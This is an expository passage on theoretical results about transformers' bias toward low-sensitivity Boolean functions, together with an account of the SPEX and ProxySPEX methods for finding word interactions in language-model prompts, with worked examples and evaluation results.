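Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time. When they drew the weights uniformly from −10 to 10, most transformers had very low average sensitivity, while LSTMs had much higher average sensitivity. With the initial weights people use in practice, both had low sensitivity, though transformers were still less sensitive than LSTMs.

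They also trained both kinds of network on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Sensitivity rose during training in both, but transformers had lower sensitivity once they fitted all the labels.

LSTMs generalised well on PARITY with 40 bits and 30,000 training examples, while transformers failed. LSTMs also fitted the training data for the parity of 4 hidden bits out of 40, but did little better than chance on new strings. Transformers learned this second function even when 5 to 20 percent of the training labels were wrong.

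The average sensitivity of the second task is 4 instead of 40, but Bhattamishra and colleagues do not credit the low-sensitivity bias for the transformers' success. They expect a mechanism closer to the one that Barak and colleagues found in fully connected networks, where gradients gradually single out the hidden bits. Transformers also did poorly with 5 hidden bits out of 100, so low sensitivity was not sufficient for success.

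In 2023, Emmanuel Abbe, Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed that networks have a related preference for low-degree functions when the training data leave out part of the input space. According to Hahn and Rofin, Abbe and colleagues proved this for two simpler kinds of model, while their evidence for transformers came from experiments on three functions. Suppose the target is x₁x₂ and x₁ is +1 in every training example. The function x₂ fits the data equally well and has a lower degree, so a network with this preference would learn x₂ and give the wrong answer whenever x₁ is −1.

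Preferring low average sensitivity is slightly different from preferring low degree. A function of these two bits that fits the data must equal x₂ when x₁ = +1, but when x₁ = −1 it could be x₂, −x₂, always +1 or always −1. Choosing −x₂ gives the true target, x₁x₂, which has an average sensitivity of 2. The other three choices all give functions with an average sensitivity of 1, although only x₂ has degree 1. If outputs between −1 and 1 are possible, the mixture ⅔x₂ + ⅓x₁x₂ has an even lower average sensitivity of 2/3. A theorem about average sensitivity therefore only partly supports a preference for low degree.

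### Large weights or strong normalisation

Hahn and Rofin's first theorem concerns layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from the d numbers that represent a position and divides the results by √(σ² + ε), where σ² is the variance of the numbers and ε is a small constant. If the numbers are almost equal, the division greatly magnifies their differences.

A transformer needs this magnification, or very large weights, to compute PARITY because attention averages over n positions. With weights of limited size, flipping one bit changes what the output position receives by order 1/n. The squared changes for all n bits then add up to a total of order 1/n, which is enough for MEAN but far too little for PARITY.

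To measure the magnification, Hahn and Rofin take the largest value of 1 + 1/√(σ² + ε) over all positions in each layer and multiply these values across layers. They call the product the blowup. For a transformer with H heads per layer, they prove that

C · E[blowup²] ≥ (average sensitivity)/√(n log n) − H/n

The factor C grows exponentially with the attention weights above the first layer. The right-hand side grows roughly like √n for PARITY, so longer inputs require larger weights or more magnification. The right-hand side stays bounded for the other three functions. However, a version of the theorem for individual inputs does require magnification of about n^(1/4) for MAJORITY, but only at or next to nearly balanced strings.

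Older bounds of this type implied that FIRST is also hard, because they allowed a single bit among n very little influence. The new bound avoids this error because attention scores in the first layer can grow with log n without increasing C, so a head can single out one position.

Because C can be enormous, the inequality gives little information about the exact weights needed at ordinary lengths. The predicted trade-off still appeared in experiments. Among networks trained on PARITY, those with smaller weights had larger blowups, and longer inputs required larger weights or larger blowups. For the other functions, the trade-off did not visibly depend on length.

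### Sharp minima

The second theorem describes what happens when the weights change slightly. Add a random vector of length ρ to the weights and average the squared change in output over random inputs and directions. This average is the sharpness. For a transformer with L layers, a width d greater than 12L and outputs between −1 and 1, Hahn and Rofin prove that

lim (ρ→0) liminf (n→∞) sharpness ≥ liminf (n→∞) (average sensitivity)/(2n) − L exp(−Ω(d))

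Ω(d) grows in proportion to d, so the last term is tiny for wide networks. The width condition is easy to meet. The language model LLaMA-7B, for example, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. If the outputs are exactly ±1, the factor 2 disappears, and the bound for PARITY is close to 1, which is the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. For MAJORITY, FIRST and MEAN, the bound is zero or negative, so it gives no information.

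However small the change in weights, there is some input length beyond which a network that computes PARITY will usually fail after the change. The theorem does not give that length, and it does not rule out a stable solution for 30-bit inputs.

The proof rests on the rarity of strong magnification:

1. Layer normalisation magnifies strongly only if all d numbers at a position are almost equal, which means that d − 1 differences must be close to zero at once.
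2. A random change in the weights shifts these numbers, and the chance that all the differences stay close to zero falls exponentially with d.
3. The changed network therefore usually has a limited blowup, so its average sensitivity grows more slowly than n.
4. A function with average sensitivity n cannot be close to a function with much lower average sensitivity.

One way to see the last step is through Fourier coefficients. Let f be the original network and g the changed one. The average sensitivity of f − g is the sum of |T|(F(T) − G(T))², which is at most n times the mean squared difference between f and g. The square root of average sensitivity obeys the triangle inequality, so

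mean squared difference ≥ (√as(f) − √as(g))²/n

where as stands for average sensitivity. With 10,000 bits, as(f) = 10,000 and as(g) = 100, the difference is at least (100 − 10)²/10,000 = 0.81.

To test the theory, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on the four functions, with inputs of 4 to 30 bits and ten random initialisations for each function and length. They kept only the runs that learned the function. Sharpness increased steadily with length for PARITY, but for the other functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased. In 39 successful runs on PARITY with 25 bits, sharpness rose abruptly just as the loss fell to zero.

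The theory may also explain why transformers generalise with low sensitivity, if training tends to find flat minima, which the theorem does not prove. Hahn and Rofin generated random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. The trained networks' outputs on all strings had lower average sensitivity than the original functions, especially after training on fewer strings. New networks trained to reproduce these outputs also had lower sharpness than networks trained on the original functions. But a random function of ten bits has an average sensitivity of about 5, and many kinds of learner would generalise to something simpler on the strings left out of training. The earlier comparison with LSTMs is better evidence that transformers have an unusually strong bias towards low sensitivity.

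### Sensitivity of individual inputs

An average can hide large differences between inputs. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, therefore study the whole distribution of sensitivities. In their setting, a network must output at least ξ when the answer is 1 and at most −ξ when it is 0, for some fixed margin ξ. They draw the weights uniformly from a bounded set and set ε to zero, which allows unlimited magnification. With probability 1, the network then has at least

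n^((d−1)/(2L) − 5)

strings of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length n.

The proof again uses the fact that strong magnification is rare. For any fixed string, a random network very probably has a limited blowup on the string and its neighbours, so the effect of a flip shrinks as n grows. Once the effect is below 2ξ, no flip can change the answer. The probabilities of an exception at each length have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, exceptions occur at only finitely many lengths.

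PARITY, sparse parities and FIRST have no strings of sensitivity 0, so almost every choice of weights fails to compute them when the input is long enough. MAJORITY has exponentially many such strings, and Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights that compute it fill a region of positive volume. This reverses the ranking by average sensitivity, in which FIRST is simpler than MAJORITY.

This partly corrects the 2024 account and partly changes the question. Hahn and Rofin allow attention scores in the first layer to grow with the input, while Kövér and colleagues keep the range of weights fixed. If a head gives the first position a score 10 higher than every other position, the first position gets 99.6 percent of the attention among 100 positions, but only 2 percent among a million. FIRST fails because of this dilution, which larger scores can prevent at practical lengths. In Kövér and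 colleagues' experiments with 100 bits, every transformer trained on FIRST or MAJORITY learned it perfectly, while those trained on PARITY failed.

Their claim that FIRST is "provably unlearnable" therefore applies only to networks that must work at arbitrarily large lengths. At any single length, a network that computes FIRST with some margin still computes it after a small enough change in its weights, so the weights that compute FIRST fill a region of positive volume. The lengths at which the guarantee applies can also be large. With the width and depth of LLaMA-7B, the exponent in the formula is about 59. For 100 bits, the formula would give 10¹¹⁸ strings of sensitivity 0, but only about 10³⁰ strings of that length exist. The guarantee cannot hold for such a network below about 535 bits.

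In practice ε is positive. Kövér and colleagues prove that any network with a fixed positive ε gives the same answer to all inputs of a given length once that length is large enough. Such a network can compute neither MAJORITY nor PARITY on long inputs, so the result cannot explain why one is easier than the other. The result also doesn't contradict the four-layer construction for PARITY, because that construction lets positional encodings grow with the position and allows an arbitrarily small margin for the right answer.

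### Flat solutions for low-degree functions

Proving that sensitive functions are fragile does not prove that transformers generalise well on simple ones. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, address this by building a solution by hand and measuring how flat it is. Their transformer computes a sum of ω parity terms, each on D bits:

1. In the first attention layer, each of ω positions handles one term. It attends almost equally to the D bits of the term and so computes k/D, where k is the number of ones among them.
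2. A small fully connected network converts k/D into 1 if k is even and 0 if it is odd.
3. The second attention layer adds up the terms with the right coefficients.

The possible values of k/D are 1/D apart, so the function in step 2 must rise and fall more steeply as D grows. Small errors in the weights then cause larger errors in the output. Lintilhac and Shaikh prove that the sharpness of this solution, which they measure by the sum of the second derivatives of the loss, is at most of order ωD³.

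They combine this with PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the test error of a network with random noise in its weights. One part of the bound increases with sharpness, and the other increases with the size of the weights and decreases with the number of training examples. The bound applies to any network that fits the training data, is no sharper than the hand-built solution, and has no larger weights.

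The new bound also depends on the number of terms, a second measure of complexity that the 2024 theory did not include. One parity term on two bits with coefficient 1 has an average sensitivity of 2, and so does a sum of 20 such terms with coefficients of 1/√20, but the new bound is larger for the sum.

Lintilhac and Shaikh trained transformers on 8,192 strings of 20 bits, using target functions of degree 1 to 5 with up to 20 terms. The trained networks were roughly 100 times less sharp than the hand-built solutions, and their weights were smaller by a similar factor. This supports the assumption Lintilhac and Shaikh made, at least in these cases. The gap between training and test error grew with degree and number of terms, as predicted. But when a network failed to learn a degree-5 function, they replaced the function with another, so the results leave out some of the hardest cases.

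The fully proven bound is too loose to explain these results. For ten terms of degree 2, it becomes informative only with about 2 × 10⁹ examples, roughly 1,900 times the number of distinct 20-bit strings. The version that is informative at 8,192 examples replaces one part of the bound with measurements on the hand-built network. It also sets a constant to 0.01, the lowest value in the range found in the experiments (0.01 to 0.1), and one part of the bound is proportional to this constant. The theorem assumes positive coefficients, equal degrees and no layer normalisation.

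### Why a scratchpad helps

Transformers learn PARITY much more easily if they may write down intermediate results, a method known as a scratchpad or chain of thought. After reading bit i, the network writes the parity of the bits so far:

tᵢ = xᵢ XOR tᵢ₋₁

Each step depends on only two symbols, so its average sensitivity is at most 2 for strings of any length. Hahn and Rofin prove a similar constant upper bound for every finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. In their experiments with a scratchpad, sharpness remained low even for strings of about 300 bits.

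The scratchpad removes the obstacle in their sharpness theorem, but this alone does not prove the steps are easy to learn. Lintilhac and Shaikh bound the error itself. With a chain of thought, each step is a parity of degree 2, and their bound on the final error includes a factor of n for the n steps. Without a chain of thought, the target has degree n, and n appears in the exponent of the bound. They state that this bound is at most exponential in n, but the quantities in the exponent grow faster than linearly with degree, so the bound should be at least exponential. Both bounds are upper limits, so the larger one does not prove a larger error.

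### Training on noisy inputs

A preference for simple functions may also be harmful. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings with randomly flipped bits but computed the labels from the clean strings. The transformers could learn sparse parities and majorities of an odd number of bits, but usually failed to learn random functions of a few bits.

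If each bit flips with probability p, the expected label for a noisy string is the target with each parity term multiplied by (1 − 2p)^|T|, where |T| is the number of bits in the term. This scaling leaves the sign of a single parity unchanged but can change the sign of other functions. For an AND of three bits with p = 0.25, even the noisy string 111 comes from a clean 111 with probability only 0.75³ ≈ 0.42, so the best prediction is 0 for every noisy string.

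A network of any architecture that predicts the noisy data optimally would then be wrong on the clean string 111, so such failures are not evidence of a bias in transformers. The bias could matter when the true function and a simpler one predict the noisy data almost equally well. Peters and colleagues report that they could trap transformers in an incorrect solution of this kind.

### From bit strings to masked prompts

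SPEX and ProxySPEX assume that interactions among a few words account for most of the effect of masking words in a prompt. The theorems in this section do not establish this, because they concern the spectrum of a function of input bits, while SPEX and ProxySPEX use the spectrum of a function of which words are masked. No general formula connects the two spectra when a mask token replaces the removed words.

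The one-layer theorem of Kozachinskiy and colleagues extends to masks, although they do not discuss this case. Their proof allows the vector at each position to depend in any way on the position and on a bit. That bit can be the mask entry, where 1 gives the vector of the word at that position and 0 gives the vector of the mask token. A one-layer transformer with a yes/no output therefore has average sensitivity to the mask of at most √n, up to logarithmic factors.

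For deeper networks, Hahn and Rofin's theorem would need a similar extension, in which every position has its own pair of vectors. This seems feasible because their bounds depend mainly on the size of the vectors, but it would need a proof. The extension would also have to cover decoders, the type of transformer behind most chatbots, in which each position attends only to earlier ones. Hahn and Rofin leave that case open.

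Even then, a limit of order √n would be too weak to ensure that high-degree terms are small. Average sensitivity divided by variance is the mean degree μ of the nonconstant Fourier terms, weighted by their squared coefficients. Terms above degree 5 can account for at most (μ − 1)/5 of the variance. To guarantee that this share is no more than 10 percent, μ must be at most 1.5, but √n is 10 for an input of 100 words.

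Researchers can measure the mean degree μ for a given prompt without finding any individual Fourier term. They can draw random masks, flip one random entry in each, and average the squared half-change in output. Multiplying this average by the number of words and dividing by the variance of the output gives μ. The R² values that Kang and colleagues reported for short inputs imply an average μ of at least 1.2 for film reviews and 2.4 for HotpotQA.

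The task itself may depend on only a few words, so a low value would not show that the architecture is responsible. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers ended up with lower sensitivity than LSTMs on random bit strings, but did not find this on two sets of film reviews. A more informative test would use a task whose correct answer has a high degree in the mask, such as deciding whether an even number of listed items remain visible. If transformers gave low-degree answers on that task and other architectures trained on the same data did not, the transformers' bias would be a plausible cause.

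## Interactions among the words of a prompt

The double negative in "Her acting never fails to impress", which illustrated AND terms earlier, is also the example that Kang and colleagues use for SPEX. They approximate a classifier's output by a sum of seven weights: −0.45 for "never", −0.61 for "fails", −0.01 for "to", 0.37 for "impress", 0.70 for "never" with "fails", −0.53 for "never" with "impress", and 0.97 for "never", "fails" and "impress" together. If we treat these weights as AND terms and keep all the other words, the outputs are:

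| Words kept | Output |
|---|---|
| "never" and "fails" | 0.44 |
| "never" only | −0.62 |
| "fails" only | −0.25 |
| neither | 0.36 |

Removing "never" lowers the output by 0.69, and removing "fails" lowers it by 1.06, so a researcher who removes one word at a time would conclude that each word raises the output. The two effects add up to 1.75, but removing both words lowers the output by only 0.08. Shapley values also don't show the interaction. They are −0.04 for "never" and 0.06 for "fails", which suggests that neither word matters much. The bracket for the pair is 0.44 + 0.62 + 0.25 + 0.36 = 1.67, which is larger than the effect of removing either word.

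This sentence has six words, so 64 runs would give its full spectrum. SPEX looks for such interactions in prompts with hundreds of words.

### Buckets and sign flips

SPEX assumes that a small number of parity terms, each on a few parts, account for most of the output. It starts with the same subsampling as HashWH, Gorji and colleagues' method for training networks. The masks are all 2^b sums of b random strings, and transforming the outputs gives 2^b buckets, each the sum of many Fourier coefficients.

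A subset's hash determines its bucket. The hash has one bit for each random string, and that bit is 1 if the subset contains an odd number of the parts marked in the string. Each bucket holds the sum of its subsets' coefficients.

HashWH needs only the sizes of the buckets, but SPEX must also identify the subsets in them, so it repeats all the runs with some mask entries flipped. The coefficient of a subset T then changes sign if T contains an odd number of the flipped parts, and otherwise stays the same. If a bucket contains one large term, the pattern of sign changes under different flips identifies its subset.

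### A decoding by hand

Suppose there are four parts and the value function, which the researcher does not know, is

f(m) = 4χ₁₂(m) + χ₃(m)

We use b = 1 and the string 1010, so the two masks are 0000 and 1010. Half the sum of their outputs gives the bucket for terms with an even number of parts from {1,3}, and half the difference gives the bucket for terms with an odd number. The even bucket is always 0 here because both unknown terms are in the odd bucket. The table shows how the odd bucket changes when we flip one part at a time.

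| Flipped part | Masks | Outputs | Odd bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0000, 1010 | 5, −5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1000, 0010 | −3, 3 | −3 |
| 2 | 0100, 1110 | −3, 3 | −3 |
| 3 | 0010, 1000 | 3, −3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0001, 1011 | 5, −5 | 5 |

These runs use eight of the 16 masks. The bucket changes sign when we flip part 1 or part 2, but not when we flip part 3 or part 4, so its largest term is on {1,2}. To estimate the coefficient, we undo the sign changes and average the values, which gives (5 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 5)/5 = 3.8. The true value is 4, and the error comes from the other term in the bucket.

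Next, we subtract the estimated term from all five rows, which leaves 1.2, 0.8, 0.8, −0.8 and 1.2. Only flipping part 3 changes the sign, so the remaining term is on {3}, with an estimated coefficient of 0.96. Subtracting this term leaves 0.24, −0.16, −0.16, 0.16 and 0.24. The signs again match the pattern of {1,2}, and this raises that term's estimate by 0.19 to 3.99. Further rounds bring the two estimates as close to 4 and 1 as we like.

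This works because one term is much larger than the other. If both coefficients were 1, the bucket would be 0 after flipping part 1, 2 or 3, so there would be no sign to read. The string 1000 would avoid this by putting {1,2} and {3} into different buckets. SPEX therefore uses several independent hashes. Whenever it identifies a term in one bucket, it subtracts that term from the matching bucket under every hash, which can allow it to identify other terms. Kang and colleagues call this message passing.

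### The error-correcting code

Flipping one part at a time requires n repetitions. SPEX needs fewer because it flips many parts in each repetition, in patterns taken from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communication. With such a code, a sender adds check bits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors.

For four parts, the simplest BCH code has three check bits. The flip patterns are {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}. A term on part 3 keeps its sign under the first pattern and changes it under the other two, which gives the check bits 011. SPEX treats the subset, here 0010, as the message. The message is unknown, so SPEX fills in zeros and passes 0000 011 to the decoder. This differs from the correct codeword, 0010 011, in one place. The code can correct one error, so the decoder returns part 3.

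A term on {1,2} also has the check bits 011, but its codeword, 1100 011, differs from 0000 011 in two places, so the decoder would wrongly return part 3. Finding larger subsets requires a code that corrects more errors. Kang and colleagues prove that a code that corrects t errors identifies a subset T if the number of parts in T plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. Wrong signs occur when other terms in the bucket outweigh the term on T under some flip pattern.

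With t = 5, SPEX can find a term on three parts even if two signs are wrong, but for a term on five parts, every sign must be right. To partly compensate, it also runs the decoder with the least certain signs reversed. It accepts a subset only if it has the right hash and its sign pattern correlates strongly with the bucket's values. Small subsets are still easier to find than large ones, and SPEX cannot find terms on more than five parts.

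### Number of model calls

In their main experiments, Kang and colleagues use C = 3 hashes, b = 8 and t = 5. Each hash has 2⁸ = 256 buckets. For a prompt with 93 to 215 parts, the code has 40 flip patterns, so with the unflipped runs, SPEX needs 3 · 256 · 41 = 31,488 model calls. Flipping 215 parts one at a time would take 3 · 256 · 216 = 165,888 calls.

| Parts | Calls with b = 4 | b = 6 | b = 8 |
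|---|---|---|---|
| 12–36 | 1,344 | 5,376 | 21,504 |
| 93–215 | 1,968 | 7,872 | 31,488 |
| 974–1,992 | 2,688 | 10,752 | 43,008 |

The number of calls grows slowly with the length of the prompt, because the number of flip patterns is roughly t log₂ n. It grows much faster with b, which limits how many large terms SPEX can separate. With 100 large terms and 256 buckets, a given large term shares its bucket with at least one other about 32 percent of the time. This happens under all three hashes only about 3 percent of the time, and subtraction can resolve some of these cases.

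SPEX saves nothing on very short prompts. Fourteen parts have 16,384 possible masks, fewer than the 21,504 calls that SPEX would make.

### Faithfulness on three datasets

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on:

- Sentiment, a set of 160 film reviews with 8 to 2,047 words, which DistilBERT classified as positive or negative.
- DROP, a set of questions that require operations such as counting or adding numbers from a passage, with words as parts.
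- HotpotQA, with sentences as parts.

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on 100 examples each from DROP and HotpotQA. A token for unknown words replaced the removed text. The experiments then compared predicted and actual outputs on 10,000 new random masks per prompt. The table gives the average R² for some of the lengths. "All terms" refers to Faith-Banzhaf fits, which include every interaction up to the degree in brackets.

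| Dataset and parts | Banzhaf (additive) | All terms | SPEX | Terms found by SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 | 0.84 | 1.00 (4) | 1.00 | 370 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 (2) | 0.93 | 150 |
| Sentiment, 64–127 | 0.66 | – | 0.87 | 118 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 | 82 |
| DROP, 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.53 (2) | 0.58 | 77 |
| DROP, 256–511 | 0.44 | – | 0.48 | 57 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.84 (4) | 0.87 | 108 |
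| HotpotQA, 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 (2) | 0.57 | 79 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 | 73 |

Fitting all terms does about as well as SPEX where it is feasible, but SPEX also works on longer prompts. On those, it was always better than the additive methods, with gains ranging from 0.04 on DROP passages of 256 to 511 words to 0.24 on DROP passages of 128 to 255 words.

On the longest reviews, SPEX explained 71 percent of the variance (R²) with 82 terms, while an additive fit with a weight for each of more than 1,000 words explained 59 percent. This suggests that a few terms account for much of the variance, at least for this classifier. Kang and colleagues point out that SPEX used only a tiny fraction of the possible terms, on the order of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ percent, but this is not evidence that the spectrum is sparse, because any method with 768 buckets would return a tiny fraction of them.

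The evidence for sparsity is weaker on the other two datasets, where SPEX usually left a third or more of the variance unexplained. The missing variance could come from many small terms, from terms with more than five parts, or from large terms that SPEX failed to decode. More model calls would not always help. On HotpotQA prompts with 8 to 15 sentences, the R² was only 0.87, even though SPEX was allowed more model calls than there are possible masks for all prompts with up to 14 sentences.

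A high R² on random masks also does not guarantee good predictions for prompts that are nearly complete.

### Removing the most important words

A removal test stays closer to the original prompt. For each method, Kang and colleagues found the r parts (r ranged from 3 to 7) whose removal would change the method's predicted output the most. They then removed these parts from the prompt and measured the change in the network's output relative to the original output.

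On prompts with 32 to 63 parts, SPEX had the largest effect on DROP and HotpotQA and did about as well as the second-order methods on Sentiment. On longer prompts, it beat all the additive methods. In the plots on Kang and colleagues' poster, the changes are roughly 80 to 220 percent of the original output on Sentiment but less than 1.5 percent on DROP and HotpotQA, so the methods differ by only very small amounts on those two datasets. The gap between datasets may be partly due to the scale of the value function, which is a logit on Sentiment and a log-perplexity on the other two.

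### Agreement with human annotations

HotpotQA's annotations mark the sentences needed to answer each question. One question asks which weekday a magazine comes out, identifying the magazine only as the one that nominated the actor George Rainsford for an award. Answering it requires one sentence about Rainsford's nomination and another about the magazine, *TV Choice*, which goes on sale every Tuesday.

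Kang and colleagues took each method's ten largest interactions and calculated the share of sentences in each that the annotators had marked. The recovery rate is the average of these shares. SPEX beat third-order Faith-Shapley and Faith-Banzhaf by 8.8 percentage points with 1,344 masks, 9.2 points with 5,376 and 6.2 points with 21,504. In one prompt with 128 sentences, the largest three-sentence interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences.

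The recovery rates were low, at roughly 30 percent or less. Even a perfect method would not reach 100 percent, because two marked sentences have only three nonempty subsets, so seven of the ten interactions must include unmarked sentences. The annotations also list the necessary sentences but not how they combine. A method that reported a pair of marked sentences would get full credit for the pair even if the network used the sentences independently. The recovery rate therefore tests whether SPEX finds relevant sentences, but not whether the interactions between them are real.

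### A trolley heading the wrong way

Kang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini, a closed model from OpenAI, a changed version of the trolley problem. In the original, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and pulling a lever would divert it. In their version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever may cause physical strain because "you haven't yet stretched". The model has to answer "true" or "false" to the statement that you should not pull the lever. The right answer is "true", but the model answered "false" 92.1 percent of the time.

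SHAP gave the two occurrences of "trolley" the most negative scores. SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". These words are typical of the original problem, so Kang and colleagues suspect that the model may be overfitted to it.

A later test supports this explanation. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing "trolley" with a synonym such as "tram" made little difference, while replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to almost zero. This is better evidence than R², because the changed prompts are ordinary English without masks. But they report no test of replacing only "pulling" and "lever", so these two words could be responsible for most of the improvement.

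Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly in 11.8 percent of 1,000 trials. SPEX gave negative weights to many words in the prompt's last sentence, which is about stretching. Deleting this sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8 percent, even though that sentence gives an extra reason not to pull the lever.

### Do large interactions come with smaller ones?

Tens of thousands of calls per prompt can be too expensive for a large model. ProxySPEX reduces this number by assuming that the spectrum is hierarchical. Butler and colleagues measure hierarchy with the direct subset rate:

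1. List the subsets with the k largest Fourier coefficients.
2. For each subset S in the list, form all the subsets that lack exactly one part of S, and calculate what share of them is also in the list. The empty set counts as 1.
3. Average these shares over the list.

Their example is the list ∅, {1}, {2}, {1,3}. The empty set counts as 1. The sets {1} and {2} also count as 1, because removing their only part gives the empty set, which is in the list. The set {1,3} counts as ½, because removing 3 gives {1}, which is in the list, but removing 1 gives {3}, which is not. The rate is the average, (1 + 1 + 1 + ½)/4 = 7/8.

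They took 20 inputs from each of two tasks, the film reviews and a set of captioned images called MS-COCO, and ran SPEX on each input until its R² exceeded 0.9. The direct subset rate was above 80 percent for every list length they tried.

A rate of 80 percent could arise without any hierarchy among the interactions. Suppose a list contains the constant, 79 single words and 20 pairs made up entirely of other words. The constant and the single words each count as 1 and the pairs as 0, so the rate is 80 percent. The paper's appendix also reports the staircase rate, which is the share of subsets in the list that can be built by adding one word at a time without leaving the list. The staircase rate would also be 80 percent in this example, but the measured rate was nearly 100 percent, which makes this explanation unlikely. Almost every pair in the list therefore had at least one of its words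 in the list too.

A network that responds to two words only when both are present still has two single-word terms in its spectrum, each as large as the pair term, so single-word terms don't show that the words also have separate effects. High rates therefore suggest that interactions resemble AND or OR more than XOR.

The measurements also depend on SPEX, which finds small subsets more easily than large ones and misses terms with more than five parts. Up to 10 percent of the variance was missing from the recovered spectra. However, SPEX does not assume hierarchy, so it could have found large isolated terms on two to five parts if there had been many. A more serious limitation is that the 40 inputs were tested on only two networks, DistilBERT and the image-text model CLIP. Neither generates text, so these measurements are only indirect evidence about chatbots.

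### Decision trees as a stand-in

ProxySPEX replaces the network with a model whose spectrum is easy to compute. It works as follows:

1. Draw random masks and run the network on them.
2. Train gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the output from the mask. Each tree asks a series of questions about which parts the mask keeps, and each new tree corrects the remaining errors of the earlier ones.
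3. Compute the exact spectrum of the trees and keep the largest coefficients.
4. Refit these coefficients to the recorded outputs if cross-validation shows that this reduces the error.

The spectrum of a tree follows from a simple recursion, for which Butler and colleagues use an algorithm by Gorji and colleagues. A leaf has only a constant term. At a split on part i, let L be the spectrum of the branch for masks that remove i and R that of the branch for masks that keep it. For every subset S without i,

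F(S) = (L(S) + R(S))/2

F(S ∪ {i}) = (L(S) − R(S))/2

Consider a tree that first splits on "never" and then on "fails", with the four outputs from the start of this section as its leaves. If "never" is absent, the leaves are 0.36 without "fails" and −0.25 with it. This branch has a constant of 0.055 and a coefficient of 0.305 for "fails". If "never" is present, the leaves are −0.62 and 0.44, so the constant is −0.09 and the coefficient is −0.53. Combining the two branches gives:

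| Term | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| constant | (0.055 − 0.09)/2 ≈ −0.02 |
| "never" | (0.055 + 0.09)/2 ≈ 0.07 |
| "fails" | (0.305 − 0.53)/2 ≈ −0.11 |
| "never" and "fails" | (0.305 + 0.53)/2 ≈ 0.42 |

The spectrum of the ensemble is the sum of the spectra of its trees. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, and each leaf contributes to at most 2^d subsets, so T trees have at most T · 4^d nonzero coefficients. Usually far fewer are needed. On the film reviews and the captioned images, about 200 coefficients were enough to match the R² of the full spectrum.

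### Where trees fail

The usual training algorithm picks each split by how much it immediately reduces the error. It can therefore learn staircase functions, in which larger interactions build on smaller ones, but it can miss an interaction whose parts have little effect individually. In the example above, the pair term accounts for 91 percent of the variance, and a first split on "fails" would explain only 7 percent. Noise from hundreds of other words could easily hide such a small gain. The double negative that Kang and colleagues use to motivate SPEX is therefore a difficult case for ProxySPEX.

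Butler and colleagues tested an extreme version of this problem. Their function is a sum of ten parity terms, each on five random parts, with no terms on smaller subsets. To learn one of these parities, a tree has to split on all five parts, and the first four splits do not reduce the error. Boosted trees did badly on this function, but when it also included terms on all the smaller subsets, they clearly outperformed additive regression, random forests and small neural networks. They were also the best of these models on the film reviews.

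SPEX is designed for functions like the sum of ten isolated parities, so SPEX and ProxySPEX have different weaknesses. If ProxySPEX has a low R² on new masks, the spectrum may contain large terms without hierarchy, and SPEX could be worth running.

### How much ProxySPEX saves

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with LASSO, an additive regression that penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. The inputs were 20 film reviews and 50 examples each from DROP, HotpotQA and MS-COCO. For an input of n parts, they used 2, 4, 6 or 8 times n log₂ n masks, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 masks for 100 parts and about 6,900 to 27,700 for 400 parts.

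Each MS-COCO image was divided into 48 patches, which together with the words of its caption made 60 to 85 parts. It is unclear how large the language models used for DROP and HotpotQA were, because the paper's main text lists two Llama models with 8 billion parameters, while its appendix lists the 3-billion-parameter model from the SPEX experiments.

On average, ProxySPEX's R² was about 15 to 25 percent higher than LASSO's, and the gap widened as the number of masks grew. SPEX was competitive with LASSO only with the largest numbers of masks. On the film reviews and the captioned images, ProxySPEX reached the same R² as SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. It was only about 3 times as fast for DistilBERT and 5 times as fast for CLIP, because training the trees also takes time. The speedup should be larger for bigger models, where the calls account for most of the running time.

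ProxySPEX also did better than LASSO in the removal test, which requires finding the r parts whose removal changes the predicted output most. This is difficult for most models because there are so many sets of r parts. But if the prediction has only a few hundred Fourier terms, one can convert it into AND terms and solve the problem exactly as an integer program with a yes/no variable for each AND term.

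Butler and colleagues also applied the same method to attention heads and training examples. For prompts, however, the evidence still comes from few datasets and fairly small models. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) propose stricter standards, including tests on dozens of datasets and blinded reviews in which experts also see random interactions as controls. They describe SPEX, whose two papers Bin Yu also co-authored, as one of the methods for language models that struggle to meet some of these standards.

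### A guarantee for removing one part

SPEX and ProxySPEX have no proven error bounds, and Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis of SPEX to future work. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves an error bound for the simpler problem of estimating the output after removing each part by itself.

Computing all n outputs directly takes n model calls. Their algorithm estimates them with an error of order ε using on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε calls, however long the prompt is. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can reduce the number of calls by more than a constant factor.

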